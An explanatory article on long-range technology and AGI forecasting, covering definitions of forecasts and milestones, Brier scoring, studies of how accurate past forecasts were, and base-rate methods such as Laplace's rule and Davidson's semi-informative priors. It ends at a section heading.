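# Forecasting distant technological futures: the limits of AI prediction, anchoring and wishful thinking, and planning without a fixed forecast

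## What is a long-range technology forecast, and how can it be scored?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a review of forecasting methods by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, dates the organised discipline to 1945, when a group under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology and its prospects for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of the same military interest, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Companies took up forecasting in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s. The methods now range from trend lines and computer models to prediction markets,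 where people trade on whether an event will happen.

Long-range forecasts look ten or more years ahead. The National Research Council notes that most of the technologies that will matter within five years already exist, so a firm can decide whether to build a chip factory from a fairly clear picture. Over longer periods, forecasters have to allow for technologies that haven't been invented yet.

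### Forecast, scenario and plan

A forecast is a claim about what will happen by a certain date, which somebody can mark right or wrong when that date comes. An example is "There is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do a programmer's week-long freelance job by the end of 2030."

A scenario describes a course of events that people can use to test a plan, whether or not its author thinks it likely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) includes one on the same question. In its "moderate" world of 2030, AI can do almost all the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people do, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a human can. The paper also describes a "slow" world, where these abilities are lower, and a "rapid" one, where they are higher.

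A plan is a set of intended actions. A government agency that expects slow progress might keep its current plan but commit to rethinking it if AI systems start to finish several-week software projects on their own. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose almost the same trigger in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that sets off a change of plan.

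Forecasts, scenarios and plans fail in different ways. A forecast can turn out false. A scenario that never comes true can still be useful if it exposed a weakness in somebody's plan, and a plan can be bad even when the forecast behind it was right. A scenario becomes the subject of a forecast when someone estimates its probability. For example, Karger and colleagues asked people how likely each of their scenarios was, and the average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%.

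### Capability, use and social effect

A clear date is little help if the reader misunderstands what it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is in wide use once people have worked it into common products and routines. It changes society once its effects on productivity, jobs or national security are big enough to measure. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

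The length of these gaps is in dispute. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though opening an account is a shallower use of a technology than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

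Karger and colleagues designed their study to separate these targets. They surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. They told all participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or difficulty fitting AI into existing work might delay its use. Participants then gave economic forecasts for the future they actually expected and for each scenario.

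The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capability by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, modestly above the typical medium-run projection of 2.0%. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they differed on how fast capability would advance. Anyone who reads a cautious growth forecast as doubt about the technology is therefore probably misreading it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also ask experts about capabilities, adoption and effects in monthly surveys.

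### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and time horizon

Even forecasts of capability differ in what they predict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) most often means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is roughly how Sarma and colleagues use the term. "Transformative AI" sounds equally technical, but it was originally defined by its effect on society, as AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

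The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to exclude tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

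High-level machine intelligence is a much higher bar than AGI. A system that did most paid work as well as people do would count as AGI even if it cost more or failed at a few physical trades, but it would not count as high-level machine intelligence. A consistent forecaster should therefore give AGI at least as high a probability of arriving by any given year as high-level machine intelligence.

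A time horizon measures what present AI systems can do. It is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. Half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail, so the figure does not mean that the model could reliably do an afternoon's work.

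The result also depends on the tasks. METR's work centres on software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on text-based tasks from across the US labour market. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Neither study's result can be calculated from the other's. To derive a date for high-level machine intelligence from either one, a forecaster needs further assumptions about physical work, cost and untested tasks.

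Small changes of wording can move the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents when every occupation, instead of every task, would become fully automatable. The 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, even though the questions look nearly equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The researchers say they do not know why the answers differ. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the occupation question can't have meant that, because it carried the same instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. The gap was smaller in the newest round of the survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, which gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói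 félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

In an online poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI exists today. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the poll's definition, in Romanian, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. This definition leaves out cost and physical work. A poll of this size is weak evidence about what researchers believe, but it does show that the term "AGI" alone does little to settle whether a forecast has come true.

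### Dates and distributions

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 2047 is the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving. The same forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027. AI forecasters commonly use "timeline" to mean a person's whole probability distribution over when a given milestone will arrive. A single date doesn't show how wide that distribution is. Two people can both give 2047 as the year by which they think a milestone is 50% likely to have arrived, while one puts nearly all the probability between 2040 and 2055 and the other spreads it over a century. Those two people should prepare quite differently.

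Each respondent gave Grace and colleagues three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that can have a long tail into the far future, to each person's three points. They then averaged these curves year by year to get the overall curve. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) stresses that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

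Averaging can also produce a view that nobody holds. If one respondent gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which looks like shared uncertainty even though the two respondents strongly disagree.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. Some respondents named the years when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two question forms, so the 17-year gap reflects the wording rather than who answered.

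### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If it does not happen, the first scores 0.01 and the second still scores 0.25.

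Because the gap is squared, a forecaster's best strategy is to state the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the average score over many such events is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't affect the second term, which is luck, and the first term is zero only when p equals q.

By this measure, the forecaster who scored 0.81 may have been the better of the two. Suppose both forecasters face ten similar questions, one always says 10%, the other always says 50%, and one of the ten events happens. The first forecaster scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, for an average of 0.09. The second averages 0.25.

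The first person is also well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely, about one in ten should occur. Calibration has to be judged over a set of forecasts, because an event rated at 10% should sometimes happen.

Ten forecasts are still too few to judge calibration. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, there is about a 35% chance that none of them happen and about a 26% chance that two or more do. Skill also includes distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which calibration doesn't measure. Someone who gives 10% to each of a hundred events, ten of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which ten will happen. The Brier score rewards forecasters who give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those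 that don't.

The surveyed AI researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. Once that year is over, the forecast will score 0.81 if the technology has arrived and 0.01 if it hasn't. Their better-known forecast, a 50% chance by 2047, will score 0.25 either way, because 50% is the only probability that gets the same score whatever happens. A fair test of a timeline therefore has to score it at several dates.

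### Why feedback is scarce

A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but someone who forecasts twenty years ahead and waits for each result before trying again gets perhaps two rounds in a career. Making many forecasts at once helps less than it seems to, because twenty predictions about AI may all depend on the same few causes and fail together. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has a track record because the event has not happened, and that good calibration on short-range, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-range, vague ones.

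Scoring also needs written rules for what counts, but rules that make a forecast easy to score can move it away from what people wanted to know. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, has to turn "AGI" into criteria that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the definition, which probably makes the site's forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

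When feedback is slow, biases that quick scoring might expose can persist. Anchoring occurs when a number or picture already in mind pulls a later estimate towards it, as when someone reads a date and then makes a guess closer to it. Wishful thinking is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it.

The National Research Council offers a different standard, under which a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This is closer to what planners care about, but it is harder to check than accuracy because nobody can observe what people would have decided without the forecast.

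### Reference classes and deep uncertainty

Forecasters without a track record of their own often rely on a reference class, a set of past cases from which they take a base rate, or how often something happened in those cases. The National Research Council describes a careful version developed by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. Experts list as many similar past situations as they can and rate how closely each resembles the present one. An administrator then derives the forecast using a rule fixed beforehand, such as taking the outcome of the closest match. The rule makes the procedure repeatable, but the forecast still depends on the experts' judgments of similarity. For example, AI's economic effects may take decades to show if AI is classed with factory electrification, but a few years if it is classed with consumer software.

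When people cannot agree on such a choice, more calculation will not reconcile their forecasts. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, probabilities or values to use. A car insurer is uncertain about each driver but has a model and plenty of data. AGI forecasters have no comparable model or data. Some of their models rest on estimates of the human brain's computing power, which differ by orders of magnitude. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. A Brier score could rank these people only after the outcome is known, so it cannot help anyone choose between their forecasts now.

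## How accurate were past forecasts of technology ten or more years ahead?

Researchers can avoid the long wait for results by checking old forecasts whose dates have passed. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, set out to do this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. He mainly found that we can learn little from the old forecasts, and he gave seven reasons.

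Some past forecasts are too vague to judge, and even some precise ones concern facts that nobody recorded reliably. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. There is usually no simple forecast from the same year to compare with theirs, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people, so nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was hard to make. Most forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody connected with even the most famous exercises went back to check the results. Where one method did better than another, we can't tell from the studies whether the method was the cause. Past forecasters also often faced different questions and had different training from the people who now want to learn from them.

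A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score, because the measured figure that year was about 370. It is much harder to score a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, so whether the forecast came true depends on how "high-IQ" is interpreted.

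Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people 15 and older. Other forecasts concerned the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which no longer existed by the forecast dates.

### The Year 2000

The best-known test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a founder of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities judge the list.

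According to Muehlhauser (2017), each judge on the panel rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation were rated near the bottom. Accuracy varied widely by field, and about 80% of the forecasts in Albright's computers and communication group were correct.

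It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. The judges also disagreed a great deal about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

The list allows a rough test of overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser interprets this using their next list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even money "give or take a factor of five", meaning a probability between about 17% and 83%. If they thought all 100 main forecasts were more likely than that, they must have given each one a probability above 83%.

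Someone who gave 90% to each of 100 forecasts and saw 45 come true would have an average Brier score of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a more generous interpretation, in which "very likely" could have meant as little as 65%. Using 65% for every forecast would give a score of 0.29, which is still worse than saying 50% every time.

### Larger samples

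One list from one book may reflect its authors more than forecasting in general. The Tauri Group, an American consultancy working for the US Defense Department, analysed 300 technology forecasts from many sources. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of these forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative information were more accurate than others, and those looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-term ones.

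Muehlhauser then commissioned the same firm, by then renamed Bryce Space and Technology, to study only forecasts of ten years or more and to include subjects other than technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. Researchers looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened. They settled 435 forecasts but lacked the time or reliable records to settle the rest, which made up more than two-fifths of the sample.

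Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 could therefore happen at any time from 1997 to 2003. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The rate was 37% for technology, 41% for population and 18% for the economy. Of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, 12 succeeded, but these were a different selection from the one Albright used.

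The study includes a baseline, which is unusual, but the baseline is weak. Mullins calculated that picking dates at random would succeed 21% of the time, and reports that every forecasting method did better. The statistical test can't support such a broad claim, because it started from the assumption that each method was at least as good as guessing and would have rejected that assumption only if the method did strikingly worse. Expert opinion passed the test even though it was right in only 10 of 58 cases, or 17%. Forecasts from trends, models and scenarios had success rates between 31% and 49%, well above 21%. But anyone who knows the subject should easily do better than random dates, and Muehlhauser doesn't find the comparison convincing in either of the firm's studies.

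Mullins also found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as those 10 years ahead, at 36% and 34%. But the allowance for error grew with the forecast period. A 10-year forecast could miss by 3 years and still count as a success, and a 30-year forecast could miss by 9. The success rate would therefore stay flat even if typical errors tripled between 10 and 30 years.

Extrapolating a trend may well be better than asking experts, but the comparison of methods doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to the subject or the people who used it. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time before Mullins removed a few outliers, and those from experts 16%. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one source, a 1964 RAND study. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68% for one of the NASA studies,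 42.5% for a United Nations study of population and 20% for one of agriculture. Documents that used the same method therefore differed by as much as 48 percentage points, compared with 32 between the two methods.

Military forecasts scored highest in this literature. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers predictions about the year 2020 published by various authors in the 1990s. Ten experienced military technologists judged whether the predictions had come true. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) gives an average score of 76%, or 89% if forecasts also get credit for pointing in a promising direction and showing significant progress.

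Many of these forecasts were easy to fulfil. One was that some tank munitions would be laser-guided, with no range, accuracy or number specified, so a single type in service would make it true. Kott says that the study dealt only with qualitative capabilities. The judges also came from the field whose foresight they were assessing, and they scored the forecasts about two years before 2020. These limits don't make the 76% figure wrong, but it measures only whether the forecasts got the broad direction right, and a procurement office usually needs to know more than that.

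All the studies that compared computing with other technologies found that forecasts about computing did well. The figure was 80% in Albright's study, and Kott reports 87% for information technologies such as sensors and electronic warfare, against 65% for physical ones such as vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but say their data do not explain why. One possible reason is that computing has followed unusually steady trends. Another is that forecasts such as "pervasive business use of computers" are so broad that many outcomes would count as success.

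### Why success rates range from 7% to 89%

Ratings of predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, show how much an accuracy score can depend on the marking alone. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, saying that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. A software engineer who marked the list Diamandis had cited gave him 7%.

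Some predictions are wrong however generously they are judged. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, which didn't happen. But many predictions about technology are harder to judge because a laboratory prototype or a product with few buyers may or may not count, and an admirer and a sceptic will judge these cases in opposite ways.

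Time limits can have the same effect. The 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 was wrong if judged by the level that year. But the level passed 380 around 2005, and the forecast would be right under a rule like Mullins's, which would allow a 28-year forecast more than eight years on either side. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the forecast was good advice on whether the world was on a path to 380 but too high for anyone who needed the figure for 2000.

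Forecasters can also raise their score by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser gives the example of predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. The software engineer who gave Kurzweil 7% gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly made very cautious predictions and bet against other people's bold ones. That is a sensible way to win bets, but it doesn't show that Caplan could have forecast the technologies on Kahn and Wiener's list.

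A baseline would correct for much of this. If a simple trend line gets 70% of a set of questions right, an expert who gets 76% has added a little, but an expert who gets 45% on questions where the trend line gets 20% has added a lot. Without a baseline, readers can't judge from scores of 76% for military technology and 45% for *The Year 2000* which forecasters were better. Kott and Perconti themselves warn that differences in method would prevent researchers from comparing different groups' assessments.

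### Expert forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. In the research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he gave specialists in politics and economics a fixed set of possible answers to each question and asked them for numerical probabilities, so he could calculate how well random guessing would do.

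The experts in the book did better than chance, though many readers concluded that they did not, or that their knowledge was worthless beyond about five years. Specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple base rates on matters such as changes of leader and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from others' descriptions. The book's "long-term" forecasts mostly covered only three to five years, because few of the longer ones had reached their target dates.

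Tetlock himself helped to spread the pessimistic view, once writing that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But he had already collected forecasts that could help test this. In 1988 he had asked 13 people for forecasts of 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he asked another 34. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them after the last came due in 2022.

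Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged whether certain borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with the other participants, who were highly educated but specialised in something else. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score for predicting the true overall frequency of change in every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

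| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists forecast nuclear weapons developments more accurately than generalists at every time horizon. At five years, when almost nothing had changed, they only matched the base rate, but at 25 years their error was half that of the base rate. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as for nuclear weapons, though both groups still did slightly better than the base rate at 25 years.

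Brier scores can look good simply because most of the events are rare. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, therefore examined how well the forecasts separated events from non-events. For nuclear weapons, the score is how often the forecasts rated a country that went nuclear as likelier to do so than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Specialists on nuclear weapons went from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, and generalists from 0.93 to 0.89. For forecasts about borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

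The 25-year forecasts for individual countries show where the specialists' advantage came from. On average, specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance, North Korea 72% and India 75%, and all three went on to test weapons. Generalists gave all three between 51% and 54%. Generalists also gave somewhat higher chances to countries that never built a bomb, such as Saudi Arabia (14%, against the specialists' 6%). The specialists' main false alarm was Iran, which they gave 52%, slightly more than the generalists did.

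The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most where causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everybody. For example, a specialist can check whether a country has the materials, skills and motives needed to build a nuclear weapon. Border changes, by contrast, have many local causes, and nobody is an expert on secession in Canada, Sudan and Indonesia at once.

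There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Only 15 of the 47 participants were nuclear specialists, and their success depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that a sceptic could call the questions easy and the period calm. But participants spent only about a minute on each country, so the specialists could probably have done better with more time.

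The study also bears only indirectly on new technology. The atomic bomb was more than 40 years old in 1988, and the question was which governments would acquire it, which is closer to forecasting the spread of an existing technology than the arrival of a new one. Still, the claim that expertise is worthless after five years is wrong as a general rule, because expertise helped over 25 years on one of the study's two subjects, although it didn't help even over five years on the other.

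### Feasibility, timing and social effects

As a plausible rule of thumb, forecasters are best at judging what is technically feasible, worse at predicting when it will arrive, and worst at predicting how it will affect society. The retrospective studies support part of this.

In the Mullins study, 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis (56%) came true at some point, but only 152 did so within the allowed time. More than a third of the events that occurred therefore came well before or well after the predicted date. These figures cover population and the economy as well as technology, so they are only a rough guide to how often forecasters correctly predict an invention but get its date wrong.

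Mullins and Fye and colleagues both found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Long-range forecasts could still have an optimistic bias, because timing errors can be measured only for events that happened, and 187 of Mullins's 423 forecasts had not come true. A machine promised for 2000 that still didn't exist in 2018 was at least 18 years late, but it isn't included in the average. Some of the 187 were not promises of anything new, so the size of this effect is unclear.

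Forecasters were sometimes too cautious as well. In Mullins's sample, the expert predictions that came true did so about six years early on average. Part of that gap may not be real, because some of the technologies forecast in the 1964 RAND study seem to have existed already. One, a light rocket weapon for soldiers, sounds much like the bazooka of 1942. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argues that anyone who projected the trends of 1966 forward would have greatly overestimated the change in transport, materials, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it in electronics.

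Technical feasibility is also a poor guide to whether people will use a technology. Kay points out that automated grocery and department stores were possible by the 1990s, but people didn't want them. Nuclear excavation, one of the worst-rated forecasts in *The Year 2000*, had a similar problem. American engineers had already blasted a huge crater in the Nevada desert with a nuclear device in 1962, so the method worked, but Kahn and Wiener misjudged whether anyone would want to dig canals and mines that way.

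There is weaker evidence that social effects are harder to predict than timing. Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's study, with half the success rate of technology forecasts, but they often gave a growth rate, which is easier to get wrong than a claim that some device will exist. Energy use was also hard to predict. According to Berkeley Lab, a 2002 review by Ashok Gadgil, Jon Koomey and Paul Craig found that many major studies had overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000, because the forecasters allowed too little for surprises. No study compared forecasts of a single technology's arrival with forecasts of its effects.

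Although population forecasts concern society rather than machines, they had a slightly higher success rate than technology forecasts. Forecasters had an advantage that they lack for most social questions, since everyone who would be over 20 in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

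## Why is a technology without precedent harder to forecast?

AGI forecasters lack the head start that population forecasters have, and no earlier machine is similar enough to AGI for its history to be a reliable guide. Sceptics give six main reasons why this makes AGI unusually hard to forecast. All six have some merit, but none rules out forecasting altogether.

### Can anyone predict a discovery before making it?

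The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. By the end of a full explanation, the forecaster has invented the wheel, so the invention is no longer in the future.

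If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can describe that idea now, but people can still forecast when it will come or how often such ideas come. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without knowing how it would happen, that within ten years one person would move a load that then took four people. Popper accepted that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction.

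Mathematicians can state a conjecture exactly, and agree on what would settle it, long before anyone has a proof. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, cites a finding by the research group AI Impacts that a notable unsolved conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. If that rate holds, about a quarter of such conjectures will be solved within 50 years. This estimate doesn't require knowing how any of them will be solved. Similarly, the usual definitions of AGI describe what a machine can do without specifying how it does it.

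How much of Popper's argument still applies to AI depends on whether AGI requires a fundamentally new approach, which Sarma and colleagues regard as arguably the central dispute in AGI forecasting. Some researchers think that larger versions of existing systems, with modest improvements, will be enough. If they are right, no unknown idea is needed, and forecasters can follow progress as it happens. Others think a new approach is necessary, and some of them doubt that present systems could invent it. If they are right, a forecaster can't measure how close the missing idea is and has to rely on how often such ideas appear. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle problems unlike any in their training.

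The argument is stronger against forecasts of AGI's effects. Someone who doesn't know how the machine will work also doesn't know what it will cost to run or where it will fail, and both will affect how people use it.

### What should a forecaster count?

A forecaster who relies on how often similar efforts succeed must decide which efforts are similar, and forecasters disagree on a reference class for AGI. Even if they look only at the history of AI, their estimates depend on what they count.

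The simplest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows only how a series of trials has gone so far. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start. The average chance of n failures in a row is then 1/(n + 1), which is the area under the curve (1 − p)ⁿ between 0 and 1. The average chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials will all fail after n have already failed:

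(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt at AGI, the chance of ten more failures is 71/81. That leaves a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

Now suppose the forecaster counts doublings of the computing power behind the largest AI systems. In this invented example, there have been 60 doublings since 1956 and 20 more will come in the next ten years. The chance that none of those 20 produces AGI is 61/81, which leaves a 25% chance of AGI. The history is the same, but the probability has doubled because the coming decade now contains a third as many trials as the past, up from a seventh.

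Davidson applied the yearly version of Laplace's rule to the 64 years up to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then explains why nobody should trust the 20%. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so with yearly trials it implies a 91% chance, as of 1956, of AGI within ten years. Changing only the length of a trial changes that figure to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones.

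Davidson's own method, which he calls semi-informative priors, still counts failures but adds some general knowledge about how hard such projects are. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. At the rate Davidson usually chooses, a first-trial chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson's central value for N is 300, with years as trials. After 70 failed years, this gives a 1/370 chance of AGI in the next year and a 2.6% chance in the next ten years, compared with 12% over ten years under Laplace's rule.

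He based the value of N on several reference classes. He considers the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he gives both an optimistic first-trial chance of 1/50 and a conservative one of 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer, and he calculates that if there have been two in history, the chance should be below 1/130. Another class, mathematical conjectures, has the best data but seems least similar to AGI.

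He also applies the method to other inventions. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and each had a high chance of success every year, several should arrive each decade. Since nobody expects that, he infers that the first-trial chance is probably below 1/100. He describes all these arguments as fairly weak.

The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 for different choices. The columns correspond to low, central and high values of the first-trial chance.

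| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The rows differ because Davidson expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, which puts more trials into the years before 2036. He combined these approaches, allowed for some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. He considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

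So people can forecast without agreeing on a reference class, though the result is a wide range. They can also use the method to find which of their disagreements affect the forecast. With years as trials and a first-trial chance of 1/300, the probability is almost the same whether the count starts in 1956 or in 1945, the date Davidson gives for the first digital computer. But changing the first-trial chance from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the probability by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%.

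Davidson acknowledges that the method ignores how capable AI systems have become, which many people consider the most important evidence. It uses only what someone isolated since 1956 would know if they heard how much effort was going into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. A critic can also object that a research field has no clear "first trial". Davidson tested alternatives in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his own. His 8% was a starting point in 2021, and anyone who has seen later AI systems should revise it.

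### How much do small differences in growth matter?

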